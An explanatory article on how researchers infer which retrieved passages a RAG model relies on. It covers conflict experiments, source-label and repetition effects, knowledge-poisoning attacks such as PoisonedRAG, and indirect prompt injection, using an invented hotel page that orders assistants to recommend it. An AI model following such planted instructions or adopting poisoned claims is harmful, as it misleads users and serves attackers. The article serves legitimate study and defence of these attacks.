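# Which retrieved passages does a language model use? What answers, citations, logs and experiments can show

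## How retrieval-augmented models answer, and what an observer can see

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called a retriever searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files, a medical library or the open web, and ranks passages by how well they match a question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, from what it learned in training, or from both. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training stops at some date and doesn't cover private documents, and because a system that retrieves passages can also show readers where they came from. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a version of RAG as web search.

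A finished answer doesn't show which sentences depend on a retrieved passage and which the model would have written anyway. A publisher may want to know whether an assistant relies on its pages, and a security team that has found a planted page in its document store may want to know whether the model used it. Both have to infer this from the answer, its citations, search logs and sometimes a display of the model's reasoning. Together these make up the visible trace, and some observers can see more of it than others.

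### One question from start to finish

Suppose a visitor to the invented town of Varnholt asks a travel company's assistant when the Varnholt Bridge opened and how to get a bicycle across it this week. The visitor is the user, and the travel company is the operator. The operator built the assistant, probably on a model it rents from a provider. An outside researcher, who works for neither company, wants to know what the assistant did.

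The assistant may not search at all. According to OpenAI's web search guide for developers, the model chooses whether to search when used through the company's main interface. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the corresponding guide for Claude, lists established facts among the things the model answers without searching. A question about only the bridge's opening year might fall into that category, unlike one about this week's cycling arrangements.

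If the model searches, it normally writes its own queries, perhaps "Varnholt Bridge opening year" and "Varnholt Bridge cycle lane closure", rather than sending the visitor's words. Google says Gemini writes one or more queries per prompt, and the Gemini API returns them to the developer. OpenAI's record of a search includes the queries "usually (but not always)". The visitor and the researcher see the same screen, which shows the queries only if the travel company chooses to display them.

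Next comes the ranking. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, set out the common arrangement. An embedding model E turns the query q and each passage d into a list of numbers, a vector, and the retriever scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

The language model receives the K passages with the highest scores. K is small, five in most of their experiments. Some systems rank the passages twice. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) fetched thirty passages by keyword matching, reordered them with a separate model, and gave only the top five to the language model.

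An operator who runs its own retriever can log all of this. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions, a shared vocabulary for software logs, have fields for the query text, each document's identifier and relevance score, and the full messages sent to the model. These fields may hold sensitive information, and the conventions let logging software cut messages short, so even an operator's own log can have gaps. An operator who uses the model provider's search gets much less information. Anthropic returns each result's address and title but encrypts the page text. In Google's example response, the search-result entry contains only suggestions for further searches.

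The passages then join the question and the operator's instructions in the context, which is all the text that the model receives for one answer. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they reach the context, so even a highly ranked page may have no chance to affect the answer. "Retrieved" can therefore mean either that a passage was in the results or that it reached the context, and the second meaning is more useful.

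The model writes its answer from the context. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, expresses the effect of retrieval as a change in probability. A model on its own gives an answer y to a question x the probability P(y | x), and with a retrieved document d the probability becomes P(y | x, d). Including d does not guarantee that it affects the answer, since the two probabilities may be almost equal for a fact that the model can reliably recall without d.

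The citations come last, and the visitor sees them as links on parts of the answer. Google gives the developer the exact start and end of the text that each link covers. Anthropic includes up to 150 characters of the cited page. On request, OpenAI also returns the addresses of all the pages the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, but it doesn't show which pages the answer depended on.

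An outside researcher sees what a user sees and, with a paid developer account, roughly what an operator who rents search sees. To see more, researchers can build their own RAG system, often with a model whose weights are public. They can then inspect every step and, more importantly, alter it. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), for instance, records the retrieved passages, the passages the model lists as used, the answer and a confidence figure for each run. But the assistant that the visitor in Varnholt used is a different system, so findings from a laboratory system may not hold for it.

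### Five properties of a passage

In a hypothetical case, five passages reach the context. An encyclopedia entry correctly gives 1931 as the year the Varnholt Bridge opened, which the model had also learned in training. A notice from the harbour office announces that the cycle lane is closed this week and that bicycles cross by ferry from Pier 6. A cycling blog lists the ferry fare for a bicycle as €4, but bicycles actually travel free. A hotel's page describes its rooms and includes a line instructing AI assistants to recommend the Hotel Lorne. The fifth passage is about a different Varnholt Bridge, in another country.

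The assistant answers that the bridge opened in 1931 and links to the encyclopedia entry. It then says that the cycle lane is closed and that bicycles go by ferry from Pier 6, and links to the same entry. It gives the fare as €4, with a link to the blog, and recommends the Hotel Lorne without a link.

Because this case is invented, we can also stipulate the results of rerunning it. Without the harbour notice, the answer no longer mentions the ferry from Pier 6. Without the blog, it omits the fare, and without the hotel page, it omits the recommendation. Removing or changing the encyclopedia entry or the page on the foreign bridge doesn't change the answer's wording.

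| Passage | Retrieved | Used | Cited | Supports the sentence that cites it | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | yes | no | yes, twice | the date, yes; the ferry, no | yes |
| Harbour notice | yes | yes | no | no such sentence | yes |
| Cycling blog | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hotel page | yes | yes | no | no such sentence | an order is neither true nor false |
| Page on the foreign bridge | yes | no | no | no such sentence | yes |

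The page on the foreign bridge was in the context but did not affect the answer, so a model does not necessarily use the passages it is given. The harbour notice supplied the most helpful sentence in the answer but was not cited. That sentence links instead to the encyclopedia entry, which does not mention ferries and so does not support it. The blog fully supports the sentence about the fare, but that sentence is false.

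The encyclopedia entry is accurate and supports the date it is cited for, but the model would have written 1931 without it. Wallat and colleagues describe the same problem using the capital of Germany. A model that reads "Berlin" in a document and cites it can print the same sentence and link as a model that produces the answer from its training and then finds a document to match. They call the second process post-rationalization. Their definition of a faithful citation therefore has three conditions: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reader can check the support by clicking the link, but cannot tell from the page whether the document had a causal effect.

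### Use is a difference between two runs

The definition of use that does the work here is counterfactual. A model uses a passage if changing or removing that passage, with everything else held fixed, would change the answer or its probability. For a particular statement s, the effect of removing passage p from the context C is

Δ = P(s | q, C) − P(s | q, C without p)

As an illustration, removing the harbour notice might lower the probability of "Pier 6" from 80% to 2%, while removing the encyclopedia entry might lower the probability of "1931" from 97% to 95%. Strictly speaking, the model uses the encyclopedia entry too, and the "no" in the table rounds a small effect down to zero. Use is a matter of degree. It also depends on both the passage and the statement, since the model used the blog for the fare but not for the date.

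The probabilities are needed because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports 147 control runs that each gave a small open model the same prompt twice, with the randomness set low. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of the runs. A single rerun with a different answer therefore proves little, and an observer has to compare rates over many runs.

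The definition works less well when two passages contain the same fact or the model already knows it. If a tourist-board page also mentioned Pier 6, removing either passage would leave the ferry in the answer, so a test that removes one passage at a time would suggest that the model used neither. Removing both would show that it used at least one. A model might also take the date from the encyclopedia entry when the entry is there and fall back on its training when the entry is gone. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They say that altering the relevant information in a faithfully cited document should change either the statement or the process behind it, and they count a switch to memory as a change of process. But an outside observer can't distinguish a model that switched from one that never used the entry. Altering the passage sometimes separates the two cases better than removing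 it. If the entry is changed from 1931 to 1937 and the answer changes to match, the model is using the entry, even if removing the entry had left the answer unchanged.

An observer who cannot rerun the model can only compare its answer with the passages, and a match is weak evidence that the model used them. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with one-sentence documents. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" when the document gives Paris and also when the document is about Ottawa. It answers "Tokyo" when the document gives Tokyo as France's capital. "Tokyo" is therefore evidence that the model used the document, but a model could answer "Paris" whether it read the document or ignored it. For this reason, Afendulev and colleagues separate the question of whether a document supports an answer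 from the question of where the answer came from.

Parametric knowledge is the information stored in a model's parameters (the numbers set in training), which it can use without any retrieved passage. Researchers can test for it by asking a question without passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) counts a question as answerable from parametric knowledge if the model gets it right in this test. Parametric knowledge and the retrieved passages can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. When both are right, an observer cannot tell from the answer which one the model used.

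A model may not use what it knows, however. Fasolino's model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly in 83.7% of runs when it had no context and was allowed to use its own knowledge. When it was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With relevant, unaltered passages it answered 77.6% correctly, slightly below its score from memory. These results cover one small model and 37 distinct questions, and other models may follow such an instruction less strictly. Still, the strength of the rival explanation, that the model already knew the answer, depends on the operator's instructions, which outsiders seldom see.

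### The distinguishing detail

An observer can avoid the Paris problem by looking for a distinguishing detail, which appears in only one passage and which the model does not already know. "Pier 6" qualifies if only the harbour notice mentions it and the model does not produce it when asked without passages. Researchers prefer to invent such details. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage that differ only in the fact that answers the question, with a different invented name or date in each. It also uses short passages about invented people and places, after checking that the model answers the questions no better than chance without them. The paper loads passages into small add-on sets of weights instead of a context, but the same passages can be used to test either method. Each paired copy also acts as a control for the other, since if an answer contains the first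 copy's date while the second copy is in place, the date must have come from somewhere else.

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) applies the same precaution to passages with false facts. Before measuring whether a model will switch from its memory to a passage, it removes the items on which the model already gives the passage's answer without seeing the passage, because no switch could be observed there. It keeps the items on which the model gives another answer or declines to answer.

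How much a detail proves is a matter of arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that "Pier 6" appears in 80% of answers when the harbour notice is in the context and in 2% when it is not; a model may guess a pier number now and then. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

odds of use after seeing the detail = odds before × (rate with the passage ÷ rate without it)

The ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, so seeing "Pier 6" multiplies the odds that the model used the notice by 40. Even odds become 40 to 1, or about 98%. A researcher who put a page on the open web and thought there was a 1% chance that the assistant had used it would raise that estimate to about 29%, which is still too low to conclude that the assistant used the page. The initial odds must account for any doubt about whether the page was retrieved.

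This calculation assumes that the model used the notice in every answer written with it present, but the model may have ignored it in some of them. If ignoring a passage has the same effect as not having it, those answers contain "Pier 6" only 2% of the time, so the rate among answers that did use the notice must be 80% or more. The ratio of 40 is then a minimum. The maximum is 50, which applies if the model always mentions the pier when it uses the notice.

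The model knows that the bridge opened in 1931, so the year appears in 97% of answers with the encyclopedia entry and 95% without it. The ratio is 1.02, which moves even odds only from 50% to 50.5%, so the observer learns almost nothing from a correct, well-cited date. Partial knowledge also lowers the ratio sharply. If the model produced "Pier 6" unaided 40% of the time, the ratio would fall from 40 to 2. A second passage with the same detail has the same effect as memory, because it raises the rate at which the detail appears without the first. The ratio depends mostly on how often the detail appears without the passage, and an observer who hasn't measured that rate can't calculate the ratio.

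A missing detail is weaker evidence, and it counts against use. With the first set of numbers, if the answer omits "Pier 6", the odds of use fall to about a fifth of their earlier value (20 ÷ 98).

Measured rates can be much less clear-cut than 80 and 2. Fasolino rewrote retrieved passages to include false values, then searched the answers for those values. They appeared in 10.8% of answers when one of the three passages was altered, 23.5% when two were and 15.2% when all three were. The rate was zero in 418 runs where the software found nothing to alter. That zero is a questionable baseline, because the search looked for values introduced by each run's own alterations, and these runs had none. A proper baseline would measure how often the same false values appear in answers written from the unaltered passages.

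A passage can change an answer even if none of its words appear there. Altering a single passage caused 35.7% of the answers that had been correct with clean passages to fail, far more than the share of answers that repeated a planted value. When the alteration was an inserted "not" or "never", only 1.1% of answers adopted the planted content, but about a quarter of the previously correct ones failed. In many of the failures, the model declined to commit to an answer.

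### Adopting a claim and following an instruction

The assistant in Varnholt made two kinds of error. It adopted a claim about the fare, meaning that it repeated a statement of fact from a retrieved passage. Its error about the hotel came from following an injection, an instruction that someone other than the user or operator placed in retrieved text. Chang and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants hidden instructions in a collection of documents and a model later retrieves and follows them.

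When a model adopts a claim from a passage, the claim usually appears as part of the answer to the question. It may have a link, possibly to a passage that supports it, and an observer can compare the two. When a model follows an instruction in a passage, the result tends to look out of place, such as a hotel recommendation that nobody asked for and that has no source. The sentence that caused it ("assistants must recommend...") need not appear in the answer at all, so a search for distinguishing details could miss the effect unless the observer knows what the model was told to do. Some instructions call for an action instead of text. Chang and colleagues include among an attacker's possible aims running a command that copies files to another machine. The evidence for that is in the record of the model's actions, which the operator may have but the visitor does not.

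When a passage instructs the model to make a claim, it is harder to tell whether the model followed an instruction or used the passage as information. Misinformation is also among the aims they list. If the hotel page had ordered assistants to give the ferry fare as €9, an answer with that fare could have either explanation. To tell which, someone would have to rerun the question with the order rewritten as a plain statement, and then with an order unrelated to fares.

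A model can also repeat planted text without endorsing it. In 57.6% of the answers in Fasolino's runs that contained a planted value, the model quoted the false figure but did not commit to it, reporting that the context was insufficient. Fasolino counts these answers as adoption because the planted value did reach the reader. Similarly, a model can use a planted instruction without following it. If an assistant tells the visitor that the hotel's page contains an order to advertise the hotel, it has used the page, since it would not have written that sentence otherwise, but it has not followed the order.

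## Experiments with conflicting passages

The cycling blog in the Varnholt example gives the ferry fare for a bicycle as €4. Suppose the context also contained a page from the ferry company stating that bicycles travel free. If the assistant gives only one of these fares, and the model didn't already know the fare, the answer is good evidence of which page it came from. In a conflict experiment, a researcher deliberately gives a model two or more passages with incompatible answers to the same question, then changes one feature, such as the name of a source or the order of the passages, and keeps everything else the same. If the answers shift, that feature affects which passage the model uses.

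An answer that matches one passage doesn't show that the model ignored the other. For example, a model might answer "free" in 98% of runs when given only the ferry company's page, and in 65% when also given the blog. The blog would then have a large effect, even though about two-thirds of the answers are still "free". Most of these experiments therefore measure probabilities or rates over many runs instead of single answers.

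### Controls

A model can favour one of two passages for a reason unrelated to the feature under test, such as having learned the answer in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by using fictional people, buildings, events and organisations. Two of their tables might describe the same invented woman, Sarah Kim, and differ only in her date of birth. They took the entities from an existing dataset and altered one value at a time. When the tables had no source labels, the 13 models in the study chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, which suggests that the alterations did not make the values less believable.

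Both tables have the same rows and layout, so neither reads as more confident or better written than the other. Position is harder to control for. Many models are biased toward the first or last passage, so researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results.

If the model favours one of the answer words, swapping the order of the passages doesn't correct for that. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, controlled for this preference in a test of Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Each prompt contained an older official guideline and a newer team update that recommended different things, such as Agile and Waterfall, two ways of managing a project. Fitch wrote four versions of each prompt and measured e, the logarithm of the odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile", for each.

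| Version | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | older, Agile | newer, Waterfall |
| e₂ | newer, Waterfall | older, Agile |
| e₃ | older, Waterfall | newer, Agile |
| e₄ | newer, Agile | older, Waterfall |

Two sums then separate the effect of the label from the effect of position:

label effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

"Waterfall" belongs to the newer note in e₁ and e₂ and to the older note in e₃ and e₄, so the label effect is positive if newness helps an answer. A built-in bias toward the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four values. It cancels out because each sum has two plus signs and two minus signs.

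Schuster and colleagues removed built-in leanings differently, by also running every pair without source labels and subtracting the result. They repeated their main test with a third option, "Can't be answered", because a model forced to choose between two answers may appear to favour a source when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Source labels

*Whose Facts Win?* examines whether a model's choice depends on who supplied the information. Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 conflict pairs from 373 fictional entities and tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The sources were also fictional, so a real newspaper's politics or reputation couldn't affect the results. A label might name a government office (Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper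 (Melvidra News Press), a private person (Matthew Chen) or a social media user (@GrantedMortal7505).

The model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. For a given pair, the preference score is

SP = P(A | tables with source labels) − P(A | same tables without labels)

P(A) is the probability of the answer in table A, rescaled so that the two options add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose table A, labelled with the registry, gives Sarah Kim's birth year as 1986, and table B, labelled with a social media user, gives 1987. Without labels, the model assigns 0.60 to the 1986 answer, 0.20 to the 1987 answer and the rest to other words, so P(A) is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. With labels, the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.08, so P(A) rises to 0.90 and the score is +0.15. When the tables appear in the opposite order, P(A) rises from 0.35 to 0.60, a score of +0.25. The average score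 is +0.20, or 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. Counting only which answer is more probable would have missed the effect in the original order, where 1986 is more probable with or without labels.

A preference in this sense is only a shift in probability, and it measures the model's use of the label. A model could rely entirely on the two tables for its answer and still score zero if the labels did not affect its choice between them.

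Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had named sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Each model's ranking was also consistent, so one that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over persons always favoured government over persons. All 13 models shifted toward newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to a large number, the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

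The prompt tells the model that the tables come "from sources", which draws some attention to sources. When Schuster and colleagues removed that phrase and the "No source available" line, almost all the models still favoured a table from an institution over an unlabelled one, but less strongly. A label naming an individual made some models more likely to favour a table over an unlabelled one and others less likely. The ranking of the four kinds of source stayed the same.

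It also persisted when models could abstain. Most models rarely did, even though the prompt gave no way to tell which date was right. OLMo-2 7B gave "Can't be answered" an average probability of 0.2%, and only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B went above 50% in either condition. Adding source labels changed these figures little in most models.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably show which one it will favour when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models this question, without showing them conflicting tables, for 15 pairs of source types, giving 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but stronger. In 38, the stated and behavioural preferences were both statistically significant but pointed in opposite directions. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people over old people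 when resolving conflicts, but favoured old people when asked.

Studies with real sources show that the ranking can vary. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a model's source preferences change with the context and are weaker in smaller models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied AI agents choosing among items from real websites. In all 12 models, coming from Facebook lowered an item's chance of being chosen, by 19 to 52 percentage points. The models differed on some shopping sites, such as Amazon, which eleven favoured and one GPT model slightly disfavoured. These agents were choosing items, not settling a disputed fact, but the results suggest that one model's ranking of named sites may not hold for another. A model's preference for a source doesn't show that the source is more reliable.

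### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether a weaker source could outweigh a stronger one by supplying more tables. They set a government table against social media tables in three arrangements and measured how much each changed the preference score from its value with one table on each side.

| Social media side | Average change in preference score |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 points |
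| One table that names two users | 6.17 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.04 points |

The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of independent supporters. All 13 favoured the social media answer when a second copy of the text was added, even though both copies came from the same user. When a single copy named two users, the preference for government remained.

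An instruction to assess the credibility of sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, worked better. Schuster and colleagues used two versions of Gemma 3 4B, a fixed teacher and a student that they trained. The student learned from 1,500 conflict pairs by minimising

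L = 0.2 × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary pairs. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the student if a repeated table moves its answer away from the teacher's answer when nothing is repeated.

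The training pairs used newspapers and private persons as sources, and the tests used government and social media. With a prompt that also asked the model to consider credibility, the trained model's repetition effect fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government source conflicted with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. When government and social media sources conflicted, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%. These figures come from one small model. An operator could delete exact copies like those in the tests, as Schuster and colleagues point out, but that is harder when several web pages make the same claim in different words.

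Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used a dataset called GroupQA. It has 1,635 yes-or-no questions on contested subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. In one experiment, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

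| Model | Answers changed, distinct documents | Answers changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, but it took more documents. (The last two columns are averages over the answers that changed.) For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have stated the point more clearly than the original web pages did, which could explain part of the difference.

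In that experiment, the documents contradicted the model's earlier answer but not one another. Naphade also started with one document on each side, then added more to one side. Answers changed less often, and the advantage of paraphrases shrank. Distinct documents now had the greater effect on Llama 3.1 70B, while paraphrases still had the greater effect on some of the smaller models in certain conditions. This seems at odds with *Whose Facts Win?*, where a duplicate reversed the result even with an opposing table present, but the tasks differ. A table with a date of birth contains no argument, and a model has no prior answer about Sarah Kim, so little besides the labels and the number of copies distinguishes the two answers. GroupQA documents contain reasons and data, and a distinct document can add more of both.

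The evidence that larger models respond less to documents is weaker. Naphade fitted a curve to ten open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 questions:

average shift in P(yes) = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This gives a shift of 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and about 12 at 70 billion. The curve accounts for only about half of the variation between models. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1-8B as ten times more changeable than Llama 3.1 70B, with average shifts of 0.075 and 0.0074. The second figure is far below the 0.12 that the curve predicts. Both figures are close to the change in each model's average probability of "yes" (0.078 and 0.007), in which shifts toward "yes" and "no" cancel out. Llama 3.1 70B still changed its answer on 12.1% of questions when it received the full mixed set of documents.

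### Relevance, style and order

Both 2026 studies build on *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024). Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web paragraphs on each side. The researchers gave a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph at a time, in both orders, and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of its runs in which the model's answer agreed with it. If a paragraph was paired with six opposing paragraphs in both orders, and the model's answer agreed with it in 9 of the 12 runs, its win rate would be 75%.

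Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the change. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should affect neither style nor relevance. Adding scientific references, a more objective tone or other features that people associate with credibility had little effect or lowered the paragraph's win rate compared with this control. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when they only added an opening line stating that the text was about that question. They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, which are all now several generations old.

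Later research supports the finding on relevance. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages can appear in AI answers, calls relevance to the question the most reproducible factor and gives position in the context similar weight. *What Gets Cited* (2026), from the software company Sprinklr, reports 252,000 trials on six models in which topic match, price, recency and position mattered most, trust cues had a secondary effect and formatting had almost none. These trials recorded which source the model cited but did not measure which source it used.

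Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates, so the writing was the only sign of a passage's credibility. Schuster and colleagues later added explicit source labels and found that the labels affected every model. Fitch found a similar result in a much smaller test, with only 13 word pairs and one small model. When both the heading and the sentence identified a note as an official guideline or a team update, this framing had about four times the effect of position. A model may therefore be influenced little by an authoritative tone and considerably by an explicit statement of who is speaking.

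Fitch also found that the size of the position effect varied a lot with wording. The model favoured the first note in all ten prompt formats, but moving a note from second place to first multiplied the odds of its answer by about 1.4 in some formats and up to 5.9 in others. The effect was strongest when the two notes were identical except for the answer. In GroupQA, with one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its earlier answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The size of the position effect in one prompt format may not apply to another.

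Larger and newer models have smaller position effects in at least one kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put one document containing the answer among 19 that didn't and tested it in five different positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Across the study, position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer. The results show that large models can find an answer wherever it is, but no document in this test supported a rival answer, so they don't show how order affects models when two passages disagree.

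### Planted false passages

An attacker can create a conflict by putting a false passage into a document collection, with the aim of making the model adopt a claim rather than follow an instruction. The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2024–25), which used a language model to write passages supporting a chosen wrong answer. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts. In a real attack, the planted passages must be retrieved before they can influence an answer, so the overall success rate depends on both retrieval and the passages' influence once retrieved.

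In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) wrote passages with the PoisonedRAG method and placed them directly among the retrieved ones. They measured the attack success rate, the share of answers that contain the attacker's chosen answer. With one planted passage among five and the strongest of their three retrievers, Llama 8B gave the attacker's answer to 41% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The rate rose to 52% with two planted passages among five. It was 36% with one among ten, so the additional genuine passages reduced the attack's success only a little.

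Dekel and colleagues suspected that the passages affect one another inside the model. A standard language model uses attention to build its representation of each word from the words before it, including words in earlier passages. If the ferry company's page comes before the cycling blog, the model's representation of "€4" in the blog can reflect the page's statement that bicycles travel free. The researchers blocked attention between passages, so the model processed each one separately, but the question and the answer could still draw on all of them.

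This change reduced the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 41% to 17% with one planted passage among five, and from 36% to 10% with one among ten. The share of correct answers rose much less, from 33% to 37% in the five-passage case, because the models sometimes replaced the attacker's claim with a different wrong answer. With two planted passages, the attack success rate fell less, from 52% to 39%. When there was no attack, the change made the models less accurate until the researchers trained them further.

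In the main tests with one planted passage, that passage came last, closest to the question. The models attend only to earlier text, so the planted passage couldn't have affected how they processed the genuine ones. Blocking attention between passages must therefore have improved the results by stopping the genuine passages from influencing the planted one or each other. In a separate analysis, Dekel and colleagues found that planted passages can also degrade the representations of genuine passages. A passage can thus affect an answer partly through its effect on another passage, and the passage that wins a conflict may not do so because of its own text alone. Blocking attention requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could test only open-weight models, mostly of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

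### From forced choices to full answers

The Varnholt assistant's task differs greatly from choosing between two tables. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, without having the model reason first or write out an answer, and they note that other methods could produce different results. A written answer could state that the ferry company lists bicycles as free but a blog mentions a €4 fare, without favoring either passage. It could also combine the fare from one page with the timetable from another.

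Measures based on matching text are poorly suited to responses that contain both the correct answer and the attacker's, because they count such a response as both correct and a successful attack. Dekel and colleagues tested Llama 8B with standard attention on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and planted two passages among five. The correct answer appeared in 43% of responses and the attacker's in 62%. These figures add up to 105%, so at least about one response in twenty contained both.

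Reasoning may also change the outcome, but there is little evidence on this. Naphade asked models to reason step by step after they had answered, and the average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. Models that reason before answering might behave differently, as they did in the position tests by Li and colleagues. Most of the models in the conflict experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and the open-weight ones have at most 72 billion parameters. The larger models that many search assistants now use may resolve conflicts differently.

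Yu and colleagues tested free-text answers in conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment, in which misleading documents accumulated alongside sound ones over several turns. They then asked the model to reconcile the documents and, in the next turn, to recommend an action. Qwen2.5 7B acknowledged the contradiction in 51% of its answers, and an automated judge rated 67% of its recommendations as dangerous. Mistral 7B acknowledged it in only 12%, and the judge rated 18% of its recommendations as dangerous. The judge agreed poorly with human raters and greatly overestimated danger, so the danger rates are upper bounds at best. But human raters confirmed on a smaller sample that models often acknowledged a contradiction and still recommended the dangerous action. When an answer mentions both passages, a reader therefore has to check the recommendation to see which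 one the model acted on.

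## Experiments with planted instructions

In the Varnholt example, the hotel's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the Hotel Lorne, and the assistant does so. Researchers measure how often models follow such instructions by planting one in a passage and comparing the answer with one written without it. A harmless instruction with a recognisable result works best. For example, if a page about ferries includes an instruction to end the answer with "marmalade", that word works like a distinguishing detail.

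### Scoring an answer

The run without the planted instruction matters more when the model is more likely to give the requested answer anyway. Chang and colleagues planted text meant to make a model answer "Yes" to any question. They excluded the questions the model already answered "Yes" without that text, and defined the attack success rate as the share of the remaining questions that it answered "Yes" with the text present. If a model answers "Yes" to 20 of 100 questions without the planted text, and to 60 of the other 80 with it, the attack success rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

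Leaving those questions out doesn't remove every coincidence, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model answers "Yes" to a question one time in ten, that question will usually stay in the test, and the second run will then look like a successful attack one time in ten. The "marmalade" instruction avoids this problem because a model almost never ends an answer about ferries with that word by chance.

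A planted passage may also change the answer simply by displacing a genuine one. In a system that gives the model five passages, it pushes out the genuine passage that would have been fifth. A stricter control keeps the planted passage and deletes only the instruction. This would also help to separate following an instruction from adopting a claim in the "Yes" experiment, where the planted text both asserted that "Yes" was the verified answer and told the model to give it.

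### Retrieval and compliance

An instruction can't affect an answer unless its passage reaches the context. The overall attack success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved)

These two probabilities can be called the retrieval rate and the compliance rate. For example, if the hotel's page reaches the context for 30% of questions about Varnholt, and the model follows the order in 8% of those cases, the overall rate is 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024, or 2.4%. A researcher who pastes the page into the context by hand sets the retrieval rate to 1 and so measures 8%.

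Many experiments do this. Chang and colleagues list studies in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the planted one, the document collection consists of a single malicious text, or the user's question must contain special trigger words. All these studies measure only the compliance rate. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) had already observed in *Rag 'n Roll* that researchers mostly studied injection in isolation, and they built a framework for testing complete RAG systems in several configurations.

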